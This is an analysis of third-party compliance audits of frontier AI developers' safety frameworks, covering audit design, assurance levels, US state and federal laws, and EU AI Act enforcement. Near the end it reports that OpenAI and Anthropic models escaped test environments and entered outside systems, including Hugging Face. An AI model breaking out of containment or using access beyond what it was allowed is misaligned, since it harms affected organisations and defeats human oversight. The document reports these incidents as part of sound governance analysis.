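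The public's misunderstanding is only part of the problem. In a New Zealand survey published in 1993 and reviewed in Quick's *The audit expectation gap* (2020), Porter attributed 34% of the gap to unreasonable expectations, 50% to standards that required too little of auditors, and 16% to auditors who seemed to fall short of existing standards. Explaining more doesn't always help. Longer audit reports brought readers' views closer to auditors' in some of the studies Quick reviews, but in a British study from 1991 they also raised expectations about matters the reports did not cover.

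In frontier AI, the obvious danger is that someone reads "the developer complied with its safety framework" and concludes that the model is safe.

The expectation gap is a disagreement between readers and the auditor about what the opinion covers, whereas a difference of interpretation is a disagreement between the developer and the reviewer about what the rule requires. Even readers who understood audits perfectly would not know whether early access for twenty customers counts as a release. But a difference of interpretation can cause an expectation gap. If a reviewer adopts the narrower meaning of "release" without saying so, readers who assume the broader one will believe that the reviewer has ruled out something that happened.

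ACCA also says that auditors fall short partly because they and their regulators disagree over what auditing standards require. Those disagreements concern the auditor's own duties, so a regulator may later think the auditor did too little even if the auditor and the developer agreed about the framework.

### Designing a compliance review

In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) worked out how an outsider could check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. They distinguish this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework is good enough. When they wrote, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

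Compliance reviews are expected to make developers follow their frameworks more closely. Research on audits elsewhere suggests that people work better when they expect an audit, and that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not raised with senior managers. The reviews would also inform the board, staff on other projects, customers, governments and competitors. Competitors would be especially interested because some frameworks let a developer judge acceptable risk partly by what its rivals have released. Most of the evidence for these benefits comes from other industries.

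Third-party reviews also have drawbacks. One is the security risk. A study that Homewood and colleagues cite counted 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Fees and staff time weigh most heavily on small developers, since part of the cost is the same however narrow the review. A reviewer who wants to keep a client may pass a developer that should fail. A mistaken failure would damage a developer that did nothing wrong. Employees may withhold information for fear of retaliation, lost pay or legal trouble. Some commitments are too vague to measure, and reviewing them can become a box-ticking exercise.

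The proposed remedies include logging which files reviewers open, running an internal review first, interviewing staff anonymously, and hiring reviewers who don't sell the developer anything else. Developers could reduce vagueness by replacing optional wording with if-then commitments. For example, instead of writing that the company "may" consult outside experts, they could specify when it must.

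A developer planning a review has six questions to answer:

- **Who conducts it?** The candidates are the Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte), AI evaluation organisations, consultancies, AI audit firms, security audit firms and law firms. The Big Four rate highly on everything except knowledge of AI. Evaluation organisations know AI best but had no experience of compliance reviews. A combined team could cover both.
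- **What may the reviewer see?** Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, describe how the company intends to govern itself. Procedural sources, such as internal reports and approval emails, show how it puts those intentions into practice. Operational sources include staff interviews and watching people work, and technical sources include system logs and the models themselves.
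- **How does the reviewer assess compliance?** The reviewer can grade each commitment as written, check a list of specific controls, or rate how mature the company's processes are. For a commitment to keep a safety argument accurate after release, one control might be that two named employees monitor it.
- **What do outsiders learn?** The options run from nothing, through a bare statement that a review took place, to a summary or a detailed report with planned follow-up.
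- **What happens if the developer fell short?** It can carry on regardless, or delay certain actions until it complies in key areas or in all areas.
- **When do reviews take place?** They can be occasional, regular, or triggered by events such as a release or a serious incident.

Homewood and colleagues combine the answers into three levels of ambition.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
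|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and an evaluation organisation | Big Four firm and experts in several fields |
| Sources | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four kinds |
| Assessment | Framework as written | Short list of controls | Detailed list of controls |
| Disclosure | Public statement that a review took place | Overall result public; summary for key outsiders | Summary public; detailed results for key outsiders |
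| Response to a shortfall | No delay | Some actions wait until the developer has fixed a few key areas | Some actions wait until it has fixed a wider range of key areas |
| Timing | Occasional | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

They consider the first two levels within reach of leading developers for a first review, but a minimalist review would establish very little. In the invented case, the reviewer might learn from the board minutes that the developer planned to hire specialists, but not whether those specialists attacked the right version. The reviewer would grade "tried and failed" without explaining what the phrase meant, and the public would learn only that a review had taken place. Such a review has some value as a rehearsal, but a developer should not advertise it as evidence of compliance.

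The more demanding versions have a different weakness because the developer, or a firm it hires, writes the list of controls before the review starts and so decides what each commitment means. Homewood and colleagues also acknowledge that a developer could decide where it fell short by selecting the findings it agrees with. If the meaning of a commitment were disputed, the developer would then have set the initial interpretation and would also make the final decision. A reviewer can guard against this by comparing every control with the framework's text and reporting any that seem too lenient.

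### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit supports.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | Confidence it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through a software interface; some internal information | No glaring problems in that system; the auditor relies heavily on the company's word |
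| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Deeper access to key systems; internal safety documents; samples of logs; staff interviews | Direct evidence supports the conclusion; can catch negligence and selective reporting, but not sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Conclusion very likely true; can catch most concealment |
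| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Conclusion holds even if a well-resourced company tries to cheat |

The levels differ in breadth as well as depth. Brundage and colleagues worry about "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about the thing examined but wrong about the company. For example, an auditor might find a developer's main product well controlled and never learn of a riskier model that staff use internally. Audits at higher levels examine more of the company. Accountants, by contrast, can give either limited or reasonable assurance about exactly the same subject, so "limited assurance" has a slightly different meaning in the two schemes. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that work at AAL-1 would not count as an audit under some other fields' standards.

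They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art. The second group might include, for example, any company that in the past year had produced a system no more than three months behind the best at the time. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be possible in 2027 if substantial investment began soon. They roughly estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at higher levels.

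In the invented case, an auditor at AAL-1 would probably accept the developer's word that the specialists attacked the released version. An auditor at AAL-2 would check this, and one at AAL-3 could also find out whether staff had been using a version without the safeguards. An auditor at AAL-4 could rule out forged logs. But no auditor at any level could tell from the evidence whether early access counts as a release.

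### Strong evidence and vague criteria

More assurance makes an auditor less likely to be wrong about the facts, but it does not make another competent auditor more likely to read the rule the same way. Suppose that six in ten competent reviewers would take "release" to mean public release, and four in ten would include early access. Even with perfect evidence of every date and customer, a reviewer picked at random would have a 60% chance of finding that the developer complied. Moving from AAL-1 to AAL-4 would not change that figure, and a developer that picks its own reviewer can choose one who reads the rule in its favor. The IAASB similarly holds that criteria unsuitable for one of its two levels of assurance are also unsuitable for the other.

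High assurance can even do harm when a verdict depends on an undisclosed choice about what a rule means. Readers may discount a three-week review, but they are likely to trust an expensive one that lasted a year, and so give its verdict more weight.

Evidence is still useful when a rule is vague. Even vague rules have clear cases. If the developer had hired no specialists at all, it would have broken its promise on any reading, and strong evidence of that would support a firm finding. In disputed cases, a reliable account of who had access and when lets a regulator or court apply its own reading later, so the auditor has to publish those facts, or at least give them to someone with authority to decide.

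When a rule is vague, a reviewer can test the evidence against each reasonable reading of it. If every reading gives the same result, the reviewer can give an ordinary opinion. If the results differ, the reviewer should report them separately. For example, the reviewer might report that the developer complied if "release" means public release, but did not if it includes early access. This is less satisfying than a single verdict, but it is accurate, and the developer can see which word to clarify.

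Making every criterion as precise as possible would also create problems. A specialist can spend 40 hours on attacks that were never likely to work, and a developer that knows the number may buy exactly that many hours. Requiring 40 hours would therefore make the criterion more reliable but less relevant. Someone still has to judge, for example, whether the specialists tried every promising line of attack, and the parties can agree beforehand who that will be. Agreeing on that, and on what "release" means, should cost far less than moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2, so a developer and its auditor should do it before they pay for more evidence.

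## Outside audits in United States law

Illinois is the only state that requires developers of frontier models to hire an outside auditor, starting in 2028. California has passed laws on who may verify or audit AI systems, but it does not require any developer to hire a verifier or auditor. A bill in Congress would go further, but the federal government currently relies on voluntary arrangements. No current law specifies how an auditor should decide whether a developer followed its own safety framework.

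### The Illinois audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the votes as 110 to 0 in the state House and 52 to 5 in the state Senate. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the bill.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines frontier models and catastrophic risks almost exactly as California law does. Its audit requirement applies only to "large" frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up could spend billions of dollars on training and still be exempt if it had little revenue.

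The duties begin on different dates.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Transparency reports with each new model; incident reports, normally within 72 hours; summaries of risks from the developer's internal use of its models, normally every three months; yearly disclosure statements on ownership and contacts; whistleblower protections; a ban on materially false statements about risk or compliance |
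| 1 January 2028 | The duty to write, publish and follow a safety framework; the annual audit, or 90 days after a company first counts as large, if that is later |
| 1 January 2029 | Yearly reports by the state's emergency management agency on incidents and possible changes to the law |

During 2027, a large developer's transparency reports must summarise the risk assessments it made under its framework, although Illinois will not yet require it to have a framework. This gap should matter little in practice, because California already requires one.

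The auditor examines compliance with "the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10 of the act, which covers the framework, the transparency reports, the summaries on internal use and the ban on false statements. Incident reporting, disclosure statements and whistleblower protections are in later sections, so the audit does not cover them. Some law firms describe a wider audit. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) refers to compliance with "the Act's obligations", and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) refers to compliance with the act as a whole. The statute is clear and would prevail, but a developer and an auditor who both relied on a law firm's summary could agree on the wrong scope.

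The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm with no specialists on staff could qualify if it had hired some for earlier work. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The act does not define "financial interest". The term plainly covers owning shares, but it is less clear whether it covers earning far more from selling the developer other services than from the audit. The act does not expressly bar auditors from reviewing tests they designed.

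The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the act. It may require the auditor to read these materials on its premises and keep them confidential, and it may limit note-taking and copying. The act does not mention interviews with staff or use of the models. An auditor who wanted either would have to argue that "materials" covers it or have it written into the contract.

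The auditor's report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied". It must describe any material deviations, explain each one and its rationale, and give any recommendations for improvement. Requiring the rationale is useful because the auditor can use it to record how the developer read a disputed rule. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether it has appointed senior people to carry out its duties and given them enough authority. Finally, the report must name the people who did the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and how the auditor managed those conflicts, describe the methods and information they used, and carry the lead auditor's signature.

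Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. The redaction rules closely follow California's. The two offices can also request access to the report, but the act grants it only "with redactions". Another provision exempts any unredacted reports they hold from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterwards.

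Only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. The grounds include failing to have the audit done, publish a required document, report a serious incident, or follow the framework. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers it is much less. A bad audit report would probably harm most developers more by damaging their reputation than by leading to fines.

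### "Substantially complied" without a settled standard

SB 315 requires auditors to work in line with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". American accountants use the first part of that phrase for their rules on auditing financial statements. Those rules, like the international standard ISAE 3000, deal with how to plan the work, gather evidence and word an opinion. They don't cover how long specialists should attack a safeguard, or whether restarting a crashed program counts as human help. SB 315 assigns no agency to fill this gap, so an auditor could follow accepted procedure and still have to invent the criteria. The standard for evaluators that AVERI helped to write is a start, but the act does not mention it.

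The act does not define "substantially complied" either. Suppose the invented developer releases four models in a year. All the outside specialists finish their attacks before the release of the first three, but one specialist finishes a week late on the fourth and finds nothing. The statute would support an auditor who wrote that the developer substantially complied and listed the late finish as a deviation. It would also support an auditor who refused to write that the developer substantially complied, because the fourth model was the most dangerous and the promise mattered most there.

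The word "substantially" is also missing from the penalty clause. The attorney general can seek a penalty from any developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and the severity of the violation affects only the amount. A developer could therefore receive a favourable audit report and still lose in court over the late specialist. An unfavourable report carries no penalty by itself, since the attorney general would have to sue and persuade a judge. The auditor's interpretation of the framework therefore has no legal force. But it will often be the first written interpretation from outside the company, and it could help a developer later defend a public statement about its compliance as reasonable and made in good faith.

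Statutory definitions settle some questions. Under the act, a developer deploys a model when it lets an outside party use, change or copy it, or build it into other software, unless the main purpose is to research, develop or evaluate the model. The invented developer therefore deployed its model when it gave twenty business customers early access, unless they were mainly evaluating it. But its framework promised to delay a "release", which the act does not define. The developer could remove most of the doubt by using the act's term, "deploy", in its framework.

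### California's three laws

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill would also have required an annual outside audit of whether each large developer followed its own safety protocol, according to *SB 813* (2026), a legislative analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law does not include the audit requirement.

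Instead, California turned to regulating the auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on the same day in September 2026 (CIO Dive). The first, *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026), creates a state designation for independent verification organisations (IVOs). An IVO is an AI auditor that the state's Government Operations Agency has designated as having shown expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and in choosing the metrics and methods for doing so. By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish its criteria for designation and develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation.

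When it writes the criteria, the agency must consider an applicant's technical staff, how it handles conflicts of interest, and its independence from the companies it assesses. The criteria include a rule that the company being assessed may pay the IVO "at reasonable market rates", but the IVO "shall not accept terms which condition any payment", or its amount, on what the assessment finds. This stops a developer from paying a bonus for a good result, but not from hiring a different IVO the next year, which is the more common way for a client to put pressure on an auditor.

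SB 813 expressly does not require any developer to hire an IVO or have an audit. Failing to meet a standard under the law does not by itself make a company liable. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under such a standard is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework".

Earlier versions of the bill were much stronger. The first ones would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models a defence in injury lawsuits. Legislators later weakened the defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, and then removed it. In July 2026 the bill would still have created a commission to write two sets of standards, one for minimum compliance with state law and one for developers that wanted to show they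 did much more. The enacted law has no commission. The agency must identify and consider existing standards, consult working groups and, where practicable, align its criteria with established auditing practice. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, so two IVOs could both satisfy the state and still measure the same model differently.

The second law covers a wider group of auditors. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An evaluator that only tests a model's abilities would probably not have to register, but a firm that checks whether a developer followed the framework required by SB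 53 probably would.

AB 1405 has stricter independence rules than Illinois law. Registered auditors may not evaluate work that they materially designed or carried out for the client. They may not seek a job with the client during the audit or assign anyone to it who had significant responsibility for the audited subject at the client in the previous 12 months. Their reports must describe what they could not assess and any material gaps in the evidence or access they had. Licensed accountants can satisfy these requirements mainly by following their own profession's rules, including its attestation standards.

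A registered auditor must follow "widely recognized industry standards" that suit the system, but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". The legislature evidently doubted that they would be. Developers cannot rely on the registry to judge an auditor's quality, since auditors supply the information about themselves and the state disclaims any endorsement. The registry is mainly useful for disciplining auditors. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the list and refer the case to the attorney general. The agency can also adopt regulations and further professional standards, so it could eventually fill some of the gaps in the statute.

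California's criteria for IVOs are due on the day the Illinois audit duty begins, and the registry comes a year later, so the first Illinois auditors will have to start without either.

### New York and other states

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which became law in December 2025, does not require an outside audit. Amendments agreed with the governor brought it close to California's SB 53. From 1 January 2027, large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. DLA Piper (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as very similar apart from the Illinois audit provisions.

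Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national compliance standard, because frontier developers sell their models nationwide. That is largely true of what developers must publish, but less true of how the rules are interpreted, because the three attorneys general can read the same phrase differently, and only the one in Illinois will have an auditor's report to start from. Other states are trying the verification model. TechNet, a technology trade association, points to an IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut.

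### Federal bills and executive action

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). IAPP's *A view from DC* noted that the draft also adopted Illinois's idea of outside audits and would have required them twice a year. Federally licensed IVOs would have conducted the audits.

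On 23 July the two representatives and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) separates two kinds of outside check:

- **A compliance audit.** Every large developer would hire a third party each year to check whether it followed its own framework. "Large" here means more than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. The rules on competence and financial interests closely resemble those in Illinois.
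- **An assessment of adequacy.** A licensed IVO would judge whether a very large developer's framework, governance and safeguards were good enough. "Very large" means more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period.

The second check is whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. An IVO would have to weigh, for instance, faster medical research against a small chance of a pandemic. No accepted method exists for doing this, and two careful IVOs could easily reach opposite answers. An IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified fell short, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not make. This would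 discourage lenient assessments, but it might also lead IVOs to recommend every fix they could think of.

The bill addresses the meaning of its requirements more directly than any of the state laws. Within 180 days of enactment, an under secretary of commerce would have to issue regulations setting minimum requirements for frameworks and for IVO assessments. The same official would set criteria for deciding when a change to a model is "substantial" and when a change to a framework is "material". The public could comment on these rules before they took effect. Developers and their auditors could then consult an official text on some of the questions that Illinois leaves to them.

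Representative Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) defends the use of private verifiers, describing them as "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". They may well adopt new tests faster. But under the later bill their licences would depend on a plan that the Commerce Department had approved, so the department's speed would still matter.

The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee, among others (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Illinois's emergency management agency can accept compliance with a federal law or guidance document in place of compliance with SB 315, but only if the federal text requires outside audits that are substantially equivalent or stricter.

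The executive branch has not required outside audits. Executive Order 14409 sets up voluntary testing, and under the accord of 29 September six companies will hire external auditors, though they have no legal obligation to do so. Those auditors will start work about a year before Illinois's audit requirement takes effect. If they publish their criteria, auditors in Illinois will be able to copy or criticise them.

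### Who decides what the words mean

| Law or action | Outside check | Who interprets it first | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audit from 2028 | The developer, for its framework; the auditor, for "substantially complied" | A court, if the attorney general sues |
| California SB 53 | None required | The developer, for its framework | A court, if the attorney general sues |
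| California SB 813 | Voluntary | The state agency, for who qualifies; each IVO, for its methods | The agency, by suspending or ending a designation |
| California AB 1405 | Registration of auditors from 2029 | The auditor, for which standards are "appropriate" | The agency; for accountants, the state accountancy board |
| New York RAISE Act | None required | The developer, for its framework | A court, if the attorney general sues |
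| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Annual audit; IVO assessment of the largest developers | The Commerce Department, by regulation | A court |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary government tests | Federal officials | The president |
| September accord | An external auditor or evaluator | The companies and those they hire | Nobody with legal power |

Legislatures have defined the terms that determine who is covered, such as "frontier model" and "catastrophic risk". They have mostly let each developer define the terms that determine whether it complied, because those terms are in the developer's own framework. A court could reject a developer's reading, but only if an attorney general noticed the problem and thought it worth suing over. Most disputes will probably never reach court, so the developer and its auditor will settle them.

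### Objections and the supply of auditors

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups opposed AB 1405. In a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they called the current supply of AI auditing "virtually non-existent". They wrote that the field lacked standard audit procedures, rules for auditors' professional conduct, and the resources for complex audits. Auditors should have recognised credentials and face consequences for misconduct, and courts and the public should have clear standards for judging their reports.

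The committee's analyst drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts, reasoning that if the main obstacle to audits was the lack of rules on who may conduct them and how, the state should create those rules. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, made a similar case for the July version of SB 813. It argued that a standing commission could keep standards up to date, while technical requirements written into a statute might be obsolete before they took effect.

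The Chamber also objected to the commission. It doubted that seven people could have enough expertise to set standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI, and said that established standards bodies bring together thousands of specialists over many years. It also asked whether the commission's standards would be advice or, in effect, regulation. These were reasonable concerns, and the legislature responded by dropping the commission. But that left the trade groups' earlier complaint largely unaddressed. AB 1405 gives California a way to discipline auditors, but neither law requires anyone to write the standards those auditors should apply.

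TechNet's main concern was that a developer might face several states' definitions of best practice, some of them technically incompatible. SB 813 partly addresses this by directing the agency to align its criteria with existing standards and to accept reports prepared for substantially similar requirements elsewhere. The risk also looks smaller for frontier developers than for other AI companies, because the three main state laws are so similar. One framework and one audit report could probably serve all three states.

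Auditors are scarce, but few companies need them. Illinois requires audits only of companies that have trained a model above the computing threshold and earn more than $500 million a year, and only twelve companies had published safety frameworks when METR surveyed them. A few capable teams could cover them all, but it is hard to find teams that understand both frontier models and compliance work. Illinois's wording allows the combined teams that Homewood and colleagues suggested, since an accounting firm can contract for the technical expertise it lacks.

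More funding could increase the number of evaluators. In June 2026 Anthropic published a proposed federal framework under which the government would fund evaluators directly or arrange a common pool of money, so that they did not depend on any one developer. It would also support new organisations entering the field and explore licensing them. None of the state laws provides such funding, and in Illinois the developer will choose and pay its auditor.

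## How the European Union reviews frontier models

The main outside reviewer of frontier developers in the European Union is a regulator, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The EU's AI Act lets the office demand a developer's documents and test its models, and the Commission can impose fines. The act does not require developers to hire an auditor, whereas Illinois will from 2028. A voluntary code of practice adds a duty to bring in outside evaluators. The AI Office is also responsible for the documents that explain the act's short, general rules, so developers and reviewers in Europe have more official guidance than their American counterparts.

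### The duties and when they became enforceable

The AI Act requires the developer of any general-purpose model (a "provider" in the act) to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers have further duties if their model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and Illinois. The Commission can also designate models trained with fewer operations.

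Under Article 55, the developer must also evaluate the model with methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The risks include cyberattacks, incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, and models that escape human control, manipulate people or undermine fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough or how much risk may remain. In the invented example, a developer that hired three specialists for a week and one that hired thirty for three months could both claim that their methods reflect the state of the art.

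Developers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. During that year, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers. In March 2026 an official said that some smaller developers had been forthcoming but larger ones had hesitated to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

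The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the act, did not change the enforcement date for general-purpose models. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Under the amendments, the AI Office now also supervises AI systems whose maker developed the underlying model. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) described the original proposal as a further centralisation of enforcement.

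### What the AI Office can demand

Only the AI Office can enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models. In spring 2026 it had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

The European Commission usually begins a review with compliance dialogues, which it calls its "first tool of choice", and reserves its formal powers for cases in which these are not sufficient. The next step is a formal request for information. If a developer ignores it, the Commission can send a second request that carries the threat of a fine, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains. Incomplete or misleading answers can also lead to fines.

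The AI Office may evaluate a model itself to check compliance when the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific advisers. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

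Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million, far more than any of the American state laws allows for a single violation.

The rules on access to models are unusually specific. A regulation in force since 10 August, described in the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), lets the Commission ask for a model's weights, source code and the infrastructure that runs it. Evaluators may also inspect and change the state of the system while using the model. They can have every level of access that the developer's employees have, and possibly more. The developer may not impose restrictions that seriously hamper the evaluation, and the Commission can require the developer to switch off logging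 that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. The Illinois act, by contrast, does not mention use of the models.

The same regulation gives developers some protection. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply and can ask to see the Commission's file. If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, however, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. It can also reopen a case that it closed based on false or misleading information.

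These procedures let a developer dispute the Commission's interpretation of a rule as well as its findings of fact. The developer can object in writing and then challenge the decision at the Court of Justice of the European Union. It has no equivalent way to get an authoritative answer when it disagrees with a private auditor.

### Independent experts and the scientific panel

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with the model's developer or any other, and whether the expert had a contract with any developer during at least the previous 12 months. None of these ties automatically disqualifies an expert. If they did, many of the people who know most about testing frontier models would be excluded, because developers are also their main clients. The developer under evaluation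 can object to an expert, with reasons, but cannot choose one.

The European Commission can recruit experts through an open call, keep a standing list, or appoint members of its scientific panel directly. The panel has 60 members, who serve renewable 24-month terms. The Commission's list of members includes Miles Brundage, Yoshua Bengio, and Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of Apollo Research. Members serve in a personal capacity and must be independent of developers.

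The panel can also warn the Commission about a danger that the AI Office has missed. By a simple majority, it can issue a "qualified alert", which identifies the developer and gives the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that an alert allows the Commission to request information, evaluate the model or require measures, and can lead it to designate a model as posing systemic risk. The Commission decides whether to act on the alert. A third of the panel's members can also authorise a request for information through its rapporteur.

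### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55. He also found the "simple request for information" more complicated than its name suggests.

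Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had asked developers of the most advanced models how they prevented people, or an AI, from stealing a model and how they monitored its use after release. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they handled outside safety recommendations. Casper and his co-authors found no public response to most of the serious findings they studied. The Commission can also ask for private records, so it may be able to tell which warnings developers ignored and which they dealt with quietly.

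More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a step before a possible formal investigation. A request is not evidence that a company broke the law.

The most serious inquiries concern models that escaped from tests. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic models also entered outside organisations' systems during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report that in November the Commission also asked both companies how many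 incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices.

In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By 6 December, the Commission had not announced any formal investigation or fine under these rules.

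In an open letter, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers ask the EU to use the full range of its powers. They also point out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and call for the capacity to check claims about computing use and test results. The second request seems more urgent, because the Commission can threaten a proportionate penalty only if it knows what happened, and 40 safety staff are few for the number of models developers now release.

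### Does the act cover a test that goes wrong?

The investigations may depend on a disputed exemption. The act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before the developer places it on the market, but the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". Lawyers quoted in October said the exemption put the incidents outside the act's scope. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

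The text offers each side some support. Article 55 requires a developer to assess risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. That requirement would do very little if everything before release were exempt. But a developer could reply that the duty begins only when it places a model on the market, and that it can assess the earlier risks then. The exception for real-world testing helps the Commission less than it may seem to, because the act defines such testing as a temporary test of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and nobody intended these models to leave the test environment.

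The Commission could more easily make a narrower case if a developer later released the model that had escaped. The developer's risk assessment for the release should have taken the escape into account, and the Commission could examine that assessment without claiming authority over the test itself. This argument would not work for a model that was never released, where the exemption leaves the largest gap.

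### What a signatory of the Code owes

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a developer can comply with the act's rules. Its safety and security chapter, which is for developers of models with systemic risk, expands the few lines of Article 55 into ten commitments, each divided into more detailed measures.

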